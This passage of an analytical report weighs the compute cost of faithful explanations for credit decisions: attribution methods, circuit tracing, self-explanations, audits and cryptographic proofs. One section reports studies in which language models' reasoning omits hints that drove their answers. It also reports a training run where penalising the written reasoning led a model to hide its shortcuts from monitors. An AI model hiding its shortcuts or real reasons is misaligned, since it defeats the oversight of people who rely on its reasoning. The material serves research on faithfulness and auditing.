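The timings also depend on more than the number of passes. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image, yet it took only 21 milliseconds, less than a single plain gradient, probably because of differences in implementation.

Results for language models also don't favor compute-heavy methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) includes Value Zeroing, which blanks out token representations and needs many forward passes. The paper scores each method by how much the output changes when the tokens it ranks highly are removed, with the same expected amount of text removed for every method. Value Zeroing averaged 0.77 on one model and 0.52 on another, while the plain gradient averaged 0.88 and 0.49. Random scores averaged 0.78 and 0.50, beating Value Zeroing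 on the first model and the gradient on the second, which suggests that either the attributions or the test is poor.

In the forecasting study, explanations that took more compute were not reliably more faithful. The study's own model produces an explanation as part of the forecast, with no extra compute, and this explanation scored 0.13 to 0.37 higher on fidelity than explanations computed afterwards. Methods that ran 500 optimization steps per batch did even worse, scoring more than 0.5 below the built-in explanation. But two other models with built-in explanations had negative fidelity scores, so building in the explanation does not guarantee faithfulness. It also does not help a lender that wants to keep its current model.

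In their comparison of Shapley variants, Marzouk and colleagues cite Huang and Marques-Silva among the critics of SHAP's original definition. A small example shows how even an exact Shapley value can mislead by giving credit to a fact that played no part in the decision.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a past default. It also refuses people with a short job history, unless they have a guarantor. Each of these three features is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others. The lender refuses an applicant who has a default, a short job history and a guarantor. The default is the only reason, because the short job history could not have led to a refusal when the applicant had a guarantor.

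| Known facts | Average chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| Short job history | 0.75 |
| Guarantor | 0.5 |
| Short job history and guarantor | 0.5 |
| Default, with or without the others | 1 |

Averaging over all six orders gives +0.42 for the default, +0.04 for the job history and −0.08 for the guarantor. The job history gets its credit from the orders in which it is revealed before the default and the guarantor. A letter that listed every factor with a positive score would include "short job history" as the second reason for refusal. More computation would not change these values, because they are already exact.

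Faithful explanations may still take a lot of compute, but a rule requiring a particular compute-heavy method could raise costs without making explanations more faithful.

### Cheaper ways to get similar results

For many lenders, exact attributions may take hardly any more computation than cruder ones. A lender whose model is a tree ensemble can use TreeSHAP to get exact Shapley values for its risk score in polynomial time. These values can still mislead, as the example above shows, but the lender would gain nothing by switching to a cruder method to save computation.

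Lenders with neural networks could use Empirical Explainers, which Schwarzenberg and colleagues built to imitate an attribution method in one pass, often with only small errors. For a classifier of movie reviews, integrated gradients needed more than five points (ten passes) to get closer to the 20-point result than the one-pass prediction did. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Shapley sampling needed 11 token orderings, or about 1,100 passes for a 100-token input, to beat the prediction. For a model that detects paraphrases, even 19 orderings did worse than the prediction.

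The last result looks too good, since 19 orders should nearly reproduce 20. A likely reason is that the 20-order target is noisy. A network trained on thousands of noisy targets averages out the noise, so it may be closer to the true Shapley values than the targets are.

Computing the attributions for the test sets took 2 to 48 hours with the original methods and 2 to 7 minutes with the trained networks. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the researchers ran the original methods on one input at a time.

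The savings require computing training targets first, which took over 600 GPU hours for the sentence model. A lender that computed Shapley attributions for 50,000 past applications would use 512 million passes, half of what it would take to explain a year's 100,000 refusals directly. Explaining later years' refusals would take almost no compute until the lender replaced its model. FastSHAP, another learned explainer, avoids computing these targets by training directly on the model's outputs for partly masked inputs.

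The averages understate how much the errors matter in a refusal letter. In one example, the trained network gave the word "running" a negative score where Shapley sampling gave it a positive one. The same mistake in a letter would present a fact in the applicant's favor as a reason for refusal. Because the network imitates another method, it also reproduces that method's faults.

Other researchers still run the model many times but choose the inputs more carefully. Kang and colleagues point out that standard methods, which score words one at a time, fail on a phrase like "never fails to impress" because they give separate credit to "never" and "fails". Their method, SPEX, looks for groups of words that act together. It runs the model on chosen sets of masked inputs and recovers the important groups from the pattern of outputs, much as a receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX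 needs about 20,000 passes for 100 features. That number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so 1,000 features would take about 30,000.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so they fit an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and read the important groups from the trees. They measure faithfulness by how well the explanation predicts the output for new masked inputs:

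R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average output).

A perfect explanation has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. ProxySPEX scored roughly 15% to 25% higher than a linear fit to the same data. SHAP scored below 0 in earlier experiments that Butler and colleagues cite, although Shapley values are not designed for this kind of prediction.

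Both methods rely on the model's behavior around an input being sparse, meaning that relatively few terms can describe it. Without any assumption about structure, the task is exponentially hard. In the cases that Butler and colleagues examined, about 200 terms were enough. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the behavior is not sparse.

ProxySPEX needs fewer passes than SPEX, but it is still expensive. Butler and colleagues test budgets of 2 to 8 times n log₂ n passes for n features. With 512 tokens, the smallest budget is 2 × 512 × 9 = 9,216 passes, about as many as Shapley sampling with 20 orders. The lender would get a more faithful explanation than Shapley sampling gives for about the same money, but it would still pay thousands of times more than for a gradient. Treating whole sentences as features would reduce the number of passes much further. An application with 64 sentences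 would need 2 × 64 × 6 = 768 passes, but the explanation wouldn't show which words within a sentence mattered.

The newest Shapley estimators still need thousands of model evaluations. Many estimators pair each sampled subset with its complement, for example running the model once with only income and debt and once with everything else. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works because Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and Thies, 2026) builds on this by using the results so far to choose the most informative subset to run next. Choosing takes time, so the method beats simpler estimators only when each evaluation takes at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. At a tenth of a second each, 3,000 evaluations take five minutes.

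### Paying for a proof

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from explanations that carry a mathematical guarantee. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks that process each feature separately and add up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

This model is like the lender's logistic regression, except that each term is a small neural network instead of a fixed weight. The method looks for the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision, provided the other features stay within a fixed distance of their actual values. A verifier, a program that proves statements about a network, first finds how far each feature alone could push the score towards the opposite decision. The method ranks the features by this amount, then searches for the point in the ranking where the features become sufficient to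 guarantee the decision. It halves the range at each step, so it needs few proofs about the full network.

They compared this with a cheaper version that tries 1,000 evenly spaced values wherever the original would ask for a proof.

| Dataset | Method | Time per explanation | Share confirmed as sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDIT | Sampling | 5.1 seconds | 31% |
| CREDIT | Proof | 133 seconds | 100% |
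| FICO HELOC | Sampling | 6.9 seconds | 25% |
| FICO HELOC | Proof | 318 seconds | 100% |

The sampled explanations were shorter, which might make them more appealing in a letter, but most of them left out facts that could have changed the decision. Here a faithful explanation took 26 to 46 times as long to produce as one that only looked sufficient, and a reader could not have told from the explanation itself whether it was faithful.

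The proofs cost little money, even though the ratio is large. If a suitable machine costs $2 an hour, a proof costs about 7 cents for the CREDIT model and about 18 cents for the FICO HELOC model. A lender could afford one for every refusal. It could not get the same guarantee for a large language model, because the verifiers do not yet scale to networks of that size.

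## The compute cost of explaining large language models

Verifiers cannot handle a large language model, so a lender that uses one has to explain its refusals some other way. In the most demanding approach, researchers trace a refusal through the model's internal calculations, using specially trained tools and hours of human work. In the least demanding, the lender asks the model for a self-explanation, its own written account of why it gave an answer.

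### Turning a network's activity into readable features

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains a block of artificial neurons, called an MLP, that takes in a list of a few thousand numbers for each token and outputs another list. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to both "red" and "transparent" in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about four billion parameters.

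A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites these numbers as a short list of features, which are patterns that people can often name. The version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* works like this:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here x is the model's activity for one token, and z has one entry for each of the autoencoder's features, which can number in the millions. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b until the reconstruction x̂ is close to x. With k = 32, the autoencoder reconstructs each token's activity from only 32 features.

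A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input of an MLP and imitates the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. Researchers can then follow the calculation from feature to feature instead of from neuron to neuron. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

### The one-off cost of training the tools

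A lender would train these tools once for each model. Shabalin and Piotrowski published figures for their own compute use, which they say are mostly overestimates. Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two older Google models. The H100 and H200 are Nvidia data-center chips.

| Tool | Model it explains | Training time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder for one layer | Gemma 3 4B | 3 H200-hours | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
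| Five transcoders on all layers | Gemma 3 4B | 140 H200-hours in total | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 2 million features | Gemma 2 2B | 210 H100-hours | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 5 million features | Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 H100-hours | Ameisen and colleagues |

At $2 an hour, even the last of these costs only about $7,700, or less than 8 cents a letter across 100,000 refusals.

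But the compute needed rises faster than model size. Gemma 2 9B has about four times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, but the compute estimate for its transcoder is 18 times as high, because the transcoder has more features, trains on more text and writes to more layers. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 2B model's transcoder would have about 63 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as the model it explains.

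Building a general-purpose library takes much more compute. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024), a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, required about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained autoencoders of increasing size, the largest with 16 million features, on the activity of GPT-4 to study how the required compute grows. They found that the amount of training text needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Compute per token grows about in proportion to n, so total compute grows as n^1.65, and doubling the features roughly triples it. They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

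More features did not promise a complete description either. The formula they fitted to the error has one part that shrinks as n grows and another that does not depend on n:

remaining error = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32 this is 0.20, so by their formula even an unlimited number of features would leave a fifth of the variation in GPT-4's activity unexplained. Some of that may be unimportant noise. But when Gao and colleagues replaced the real activity at one layer with the 16-million-feature reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

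### Tracing a single output

A circuit is a part of a network's internal computation said to produce a given behavior. Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

They start by running the prompt and replacing every MLP with the transcoder's features. The transcoder makes errors, so they add a correction for each one, which makes the output match the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one token to another. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features:

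contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

They then remove the nodes that matter least. The default setting cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behavior explained by about 20%. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so people have to work out what the features mean and group similar ones together. Finally, the researchers test their interpretation by turning features up or down in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

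In one example, a small research model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter, and those features activate others that promote "DAG".

The compute per output depends on the number of active features, because each feature in the graph needs its own backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues report roughly 100 active features per token, so a full graph for the lender's 512-token application would take about 51,000 backward passes, five times the number of passes in the Shapley example. In practice, researchers stop earlier. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) allows at most 4,096 features per graph. A graph of that size would probably cost a few cents for a model with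 four billion parameters.

Human labor costs far more than compute. Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues work, estimates that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

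If each attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, and an analyst costs $50 an hour, each understood output costs $600. Even one attempt at each of the lender's 100,000 refusals would take 300,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 150 people. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws these graphs for popular open models, which saves engineering time but leaves most of the interpretation to people. So premise 1, that faithful explanations cost far more than plausible ones, seems right for circuit tracing if its explanations are faithful, but the main expense is labor, not compute.

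### Whether the traced circuits are faithful

An attribution graph always reproduces the model's output on its own prompt because the researchers add corrections until it does, so the match is no evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanism by switching off features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of switching the first one off. When they compared the effects of larger disturbances in the original model and its replacement, the two agreed fairly well one layer later but diverged over many layers.

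Freezing attention can also hide the most important step. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, had to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked option B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A graph of a credit decision could fail in the same way, showing only that the model wrote "refuse" because it had marked refusal as the right answer.

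Shabalin and Piotrowski raise a more basic doubt about the features. They checked whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the real MLP does. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder for a late layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Nearly all of that score came from features that closely copied a single neuron of the original model, and the remaining features together scored about 0.05.

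Adding features did not help much. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that appeared in both. Raising the number of features from 32,000 to a million increased this count from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer already has 20,480 neuron directions, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and these need no additional training.

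They also tried using the strongest neurons directly, with a small trained correction to the output. This predicted the model's behavior better than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. But transcoders often single out specific two-word phrases, which neurons almost never do, and some of the public transcoders gave more complete attribution graphs. The tests covered models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. Still, the result resembles the earlier one for attributions, where a plain gradient sometimes beat methods that used thousands of passes.

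Graphs can nevertheless contain information that methods using less compute miss. Zhao and colleagues built a graph for each step of written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from the graph's shape. On synthetic arithmetic, the classifier rated a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random right one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method that did not use graphs. On school math word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps in the word problems, the classifier also flagged about 80% of the right ones. Zhao and colleagues say their method takes orders of magnitude more resources than the alternatives, and they present it as a scientific instrument, not a practical checker.

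### Circuits with a guarantee

A lender might want proof that a circuit is the right one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find such circuits in simple feedforward networks. A typical task is to find the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. They proved that many such tasks are intractable, that many remain so even when certain properties of the network or circuit are small, and that approximate versions can be intractable too. Like the results for attributions, these concern the worst case.

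Some weaker tasks are tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and has at least one essential part, though its other parts may be unnecessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares the number of checks that different searches need. For a network with 1,000 parts, the search that Adolfi and colleagues designed for quasi-minimal circuits needs about 10 checks. Trying to remove each part once takes 1,000, and repeating this until no single part can be removed without breaking the circuit may take about 500,000. Even then, removing two parts together might still leave a working circuit.

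Each check can itself take a lot of compute. Hadad and colleagues compared two ways of checking whether a smaller circuit from an image network still matches the full network. The sampling method compares their outputs on three images. The proof method uses a verifier to show that the outputs stay close for every slightly altered version of those images, an infinite number of inputs.

| Task | Parts in the network | Time with sampling | Sampled circuits that held up | Time with proof |
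|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway position | 8 filters | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 180 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |

All the circuits found with proofs were reliable, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as much computing time as sampling. They were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, so nobody could have told from size which circuits were reliable. The ratio of computing times is the kind that premise 1 describes, and here it comes from compute alone. The cost is still small, since 2,971 seconds at $2 an hour comes to $1.65.

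But the networks are tiny. A language model with four billion parameters has nearly 400,000 times as many as the digit network, which has 10,479. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. A stronger guarantee can also make the circuit useless as an explanation, because the circuit leaves out almost nothing. When Hadad and colleagues allowed the digit images to be altered five times as much, the proven circuits contained on average 29 of the 31 neurons.

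### Asking the model

A self-explanation needs no special tools. A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, so writing a 150-token explanation takes about 30% as much arithmetic as reading the 512-token application. Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes only about as much arithmetic as reading the application four times, but it takes longer because the model writes one token at a time.

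Early tests of whether models' explanations were faithful gave poor results. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but gave other reasons for their choices. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

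In the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. For *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer usually changed on some tasks but rarely changed on others, which suggests that the model had reached those answers some other way. On most of the tasks studied, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

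Developers train newer models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

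These tests look for one omission that the researchers planted. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in related cases. They measured

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

Suppose an observer who sees only a refusal predicts 70% of the lender's decisions on similar applications, and one who also reads the explanation predicts 76%. The explanation removed a fifth of the errors, a gain of 0.06 / 0.30 = 20%. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of its answers, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about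 it that an outsider lacks.

However, they classed 5% to 15% of the self-explanations as egregiously misleading. If that rate applied to the lender, 5,000 to 15,000 of its 100,000 letters a year would seriously misdescribe the decision.

The favorable result is compatible with the older ones. An explanation that correctly describes how a model weighs income and debt will improve predictions for most applicants, even if it omits the influence of the applicant's name. Self-explanations appear to be better at conveying a model's general policy than at revealing an influence that the model has learned not to mention or cannot report. In a refusal letter, that missing influence may be what the applicant needs to know. Factor ratings are also a weak point, with low scores in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

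Self-explanations are partly faithful at almost no cost, while circuit tracing costs hundreds of dollars per success and has unresolved faithfulness problems. The circuit-tracing studies did not use the prediction test, so it is unclear whether spending an extra $600 would produce a larger gain.

### Penalizing what a model writes

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google on October 13, 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

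The 61% fall does not measure the fall in shortcuts. Suppose the percentages refer to all shortcuts taken and the model faced the same tasks throughout. Out of 100 shortcuts at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 and hidden 11. Afterwards it would have mentioned about 35 and hidden about 20. Total shortcuts would have fallen by 45%, but hidden ones would have nearly doubled. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement and missed the increase in hidden shortcuts.

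Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Training against the text can change the text more than the behavior, which makes the text less useful for detecting the behavior. A lender could cause the same problem by training its model to write explanations that reviewers rate highly, if the reviewers cannot check them against the model's decisions.

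The accident is much weaker evidence about regulation. A training penalty adjusts the model's weights directly and repeatedly, whereas a law or a yearly audit affects the model only through the provider's choices. Regulation would have a similar effect only if the provider trained the model on the regulator's criteria, or on something close to them. The accident was also a single run, and it concerned shortcuts rather than reasons for decisions about people. Compute played no part in it either, since a sentence admitting a shortcut takes no more compute than a sentence about something else.

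## What an auditor can check, and at what cost

Whichever method a lender uses to explain its refusals, its incentive to be accurate depends on whether anyone can catch it when it is not. The deterrence condition from the five-step argument, p(V + L) ≥ V + G, shows how much this matters. Solving it for the penalty gives

L ≥ (V + G)/p − V,

where p is the overall chance of getting caught, V is what the firm gains from a misleading letter and G is the cost gap. In the earlier example of a false reason that hid a $50 practice, the required penalty was $9,970. If faithful explanations became free, that figure would fall only to $9,950. If the chance of getting caught doubled, it would fall to $4,960.

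Compute costs matter more to a firm with nothing to hide. When V is zero, the required penalty is G/p, so halving the cost gap G lowers it as much as doubling p, the chance of getting caught. The lender must explain all 100,000 refusals, but an auditor needs to check only a sample. The cost of that check depends mainly on what the auditor is allowed to do with the model.

### Checking with past decisions only

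Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study an auditor who receives a random sample of n applicants, with the data, the decision and the explanation for each, but who cannot submit an invented application. The auditor tries to estimate L_γ, the share of explanations whose local loss (how often an explanation's rule and the model disagree inside its region) is at least γ. An estimate A counts as accurate if

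L_γ(1+ε₁) − ε₂ ≤ A ≤ L_γ(1−ε₁) + ε₂,

where γ(1 ± ε₁) is the tolerance with some slack, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the share itself.

The difficulty depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. Take ε₁ and ε₂ below 1/48, γ below 1/3, λ below ε₂², and a population in which at least one feature varies continuously. Then for every auditor there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 whenever

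n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. In the other direction, an auditor can succeed by splitting the sample in two and using one half to check the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this takes

n = 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²).

Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so narrow explanations are the hard ones to audit.

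Suppose each explanation covers one applicant in a million, and a consumer group has collected 10,000 decisions. On average, an explanation has 0.01 neighbors in the collection, so only about 100 of the 10,000 explanations have even one. The group would need about 30 million decisions to find an average of 30 neighbors for each explanation.

Those 100 comparisons would reveal little about how many explanations are unacceptable. Suppose 10 of them contradict the explanation. Every rule may fail for a tenth of the people it covers, or a tenth of the rules may be completely made up. With a tolerance of 0.2, all the explanations are acceptable in the first case, but a tenth are unacceptable in the second. Checking one neighbor per explanation cannot distinguish the two cases, and the proof of the lower bound relies on the same difficulty. A group that collected only refusal letters would learn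 even less, because only an accepted applicant can contradict a rule about whom the lender refuses.

The formal upper and lower bounds on the number of decisions an audit needs are very far apart. With ε₁ and ε₂ at 0.01 and γ at 0.1, the upper bound is about a trillion decisions, over 100 times the world's population. The version of the lower bound in the paper's proof, 1/(2592 λ^(1 − 8ε)), rules out only audits with fewer than about 130 decisions. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the required number of decisions grows than of how large it is.

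Regions this small are plausible when a model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population spread over three concentric spheres. For anyone on the outer sphere, an explanation with a linear rule must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 14 features, that limit is one person in 1.6 million. The example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that simple rules about a few facts can be auditable. If a letter's rule covered 5% of applicants, the group's 10,000 decisions would include about 500 neighbors.

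A later paper, *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026), supports the negative result for the simplest kind of rule, which gives everyone in the region the same decision. It studies how many random cases a learner needs to estimate the average decision around each applicant. That number grows with the size of the largest group of applicants who all lie outside one another's regions, which is huge when the regions are tiny. In some settings the task is impossible even for a learner who knows the model exactly, because the average also depends on which applicants exist. An auditor therefore needs realistic applications as well as access to the model.

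These bounds do not cover Shapley values, which have no region or rule to test. Past decisions may be even less useful for checking them, because Günther and colleagues extend their negative results on SHAP to any finite number of explanations. Other applicants' decisions would therefore not expose a false SHAP explanation unless the auditor knows that the model is simple enough. Premise 2, that auditors cannot easily tell faithful explanations from plausible ones, largely holds at this level of access.

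### Checking with free queries

An auditor who can query the model can invent the missing neighbors. To check a claim about one factor, the auditor replaces that factor n times and counts how often the decision changes. Zhang and colleagues give the variance of this estimate as Δ(1 − Δ)/n, where Δ is the factor's true influence. The variance is largest when Δ is 0.5, so estimating any influence to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires

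1.96 × √(0.25/n) ≤ 0.1, or n ≈ 96.

Checking five factors takes 480 model calls per decision. If 5% of the lender's explanations are unfaithful, a random sample of 59 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). Checking all 59 takes 28,320 calls, whether the lender refuses ten thousand people a year or ten million.

| Share of explanations that are unfaithful | Decisions to sample | Model calls |
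|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 13,920 |
| 5% | 59 | 28,320 |
| 1% | 299 | 143,520 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,437,600 |

Measuring the same influences for all 100,000 refusals would take the lender 48 million calls, about 1,700 times as many as the 59-decision audit. If the model costs $1 per million input tokens and each application has 512 tokens, the 59-decision audit costs about $15 in compute, and even the audit in the last row costs less than $750.

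A check this cheap can change the lender's incentives. Suppose the lender hides the $50 practice in 5% of its letters, gaining $250,000 in total and saving $500 in computation. With an audit every year, p is 0.95. If a single exposed letter makes the lender forfeit the full $250,000, an additional penalty of about $13,700 is enough to deter it.

This arithmetic assumes that each check is decisive, but at 96 replacements it is not quite. The audit produces 59 × 5 = 295 estimates, and even if every letter is accurate, up to about 15 of the estimates will be off by more than 0.1. If the auditor counts only gaps above 0.2, the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit falls below 3%. The auditor would still catch a misstatement of 0.3 about 97% of the time, but would miss many smaller ones. More calls would not reveal the interactions that single-factor tests miss.

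An auditor who cares more about incentives than about proving a particular letter false can use far fewer calls. Zhang and colleagues penalize a stated influence r by its squared distance from the estimate, and the expected penalty is

(r − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The second term does not depend on r, so the accurate report has the lowest expected penalty for any n, as long as the auditor's choice of factors does not depend on the report. With three replacements per factor, checking 59 decisions takes only 885 calls.

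*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a feature ever affects a model's decisions. The auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. A single pair with different decisions shows that the feature has an effect, so no estimate is needed. If at least a share ε of all pairs would get different decisions, about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random pairs are enough to find one with probability 1 − δ. For a feature that changes the decision in 1% of pairs, 300 random pairs give a 95% chance.

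Explanations can reduce the number of queries further. *XAudit* shows that one query is enough for a linear model if the provider returns a counterfactual explanation, the closest application that would have received the opposite decision. The two applications differ in the direction of the model's weights, so any feature that is the same in both has a weight of zero. Anchors, which describe a region where everyone gets the same decision, reduced the number of queries in experiments but do not help in the worst case. For a decision tree whose explanations show the path to each decision, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree.

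These shortcuts assume that the provider answers truthfully and has agreed on an explanation method beforehand. They help an auditor who wants to use explanations to examine a model, but not one who suspects that the explanations are false.

A provider can also test its own explanations before sending them. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a system that runs the target model to test an explanation's claims, and it argues that the reduction in unsupported statements justifies the extra computation. Like an auditor, the system needs query access and inputs it can edit. Its faithfulness score uses tests derived from each explanation's own claims, so some explanations face easier tests than others, and a lender graded this way might score better by claiming less.

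### Proving that the lender ran the stated method

The spot check also assumes that the auditor queries the same model the lender uses. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars behave differently when tested. An auditor could resubmit the 59 sampled applications and compare the results with the decisions in the letters. If a substitute model disagreed with the real one on 5% of applications, the comparison would expose it 95% of the time. But a lender that recognized the old applications could return the old decisions.

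A stronger check uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to LIME explanations. The lender publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. With each decision, it then sends the applicant an explanation and a proof that the applicant can check. The proof shows that the committed model produced the decision and that the agreed version of LIME produced the explanation.

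LIME depends on randomly chosen neighbors, so a lender could rerun it until the result looked harmless. To prevent this, *ExpProof* adds a random number the lender has committed to and another the applicant supplies, then uses the sum to choose the neighbors. The lender also supplies LIME's fitted formula and figures that bound how far it can be from the best fit. Checking these inside the proof takes less work than repeating the fit.

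With 300 neighbors per explanation, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and verifying it took at most 0.12 seconds. At $2 an hour for the server, a proof would cost the lender about 5 cents, and verifying 100,000 of them would take a little over three hours. The lender bears nearly all the cost, and the auditor can check every letter instead of a sample. A variant that first searches for the nearest applicant with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes per proof. Its explanations were as faithful as standard LIME's, and sometimes more faithful.

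However, the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had only five or six trees. Scaramuzza and colleagues timed proofs of a single model output, with no explanation. For two small models of tabular data, a proof took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model. Proofs for image networks with up to 3.5 million parameters took about 8 seconds. They also cite a system that needs less compute but gives weaker guarantees, which takes 22 seconds to produce one token with a seven-billion-parameter language model. At that speed, the 10,240 passes in the Shapley example would take about 63 hours.

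A provider can reduce the average computing time per decision by proving only some outputs. Proving one logistic regression decision in 1,000 would add an average of about 0.6 milliseconds per decision. In the studies that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, running a model on secure hardware instead took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as running it normally, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

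A proof of correct computation that covers only the audited cases shows what the committed model does, but not which model the lender runs the rest of the time. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. *ExpProof* avoids the gap for any applicant who receives a proof, because the proof covers that applicant's own decision.

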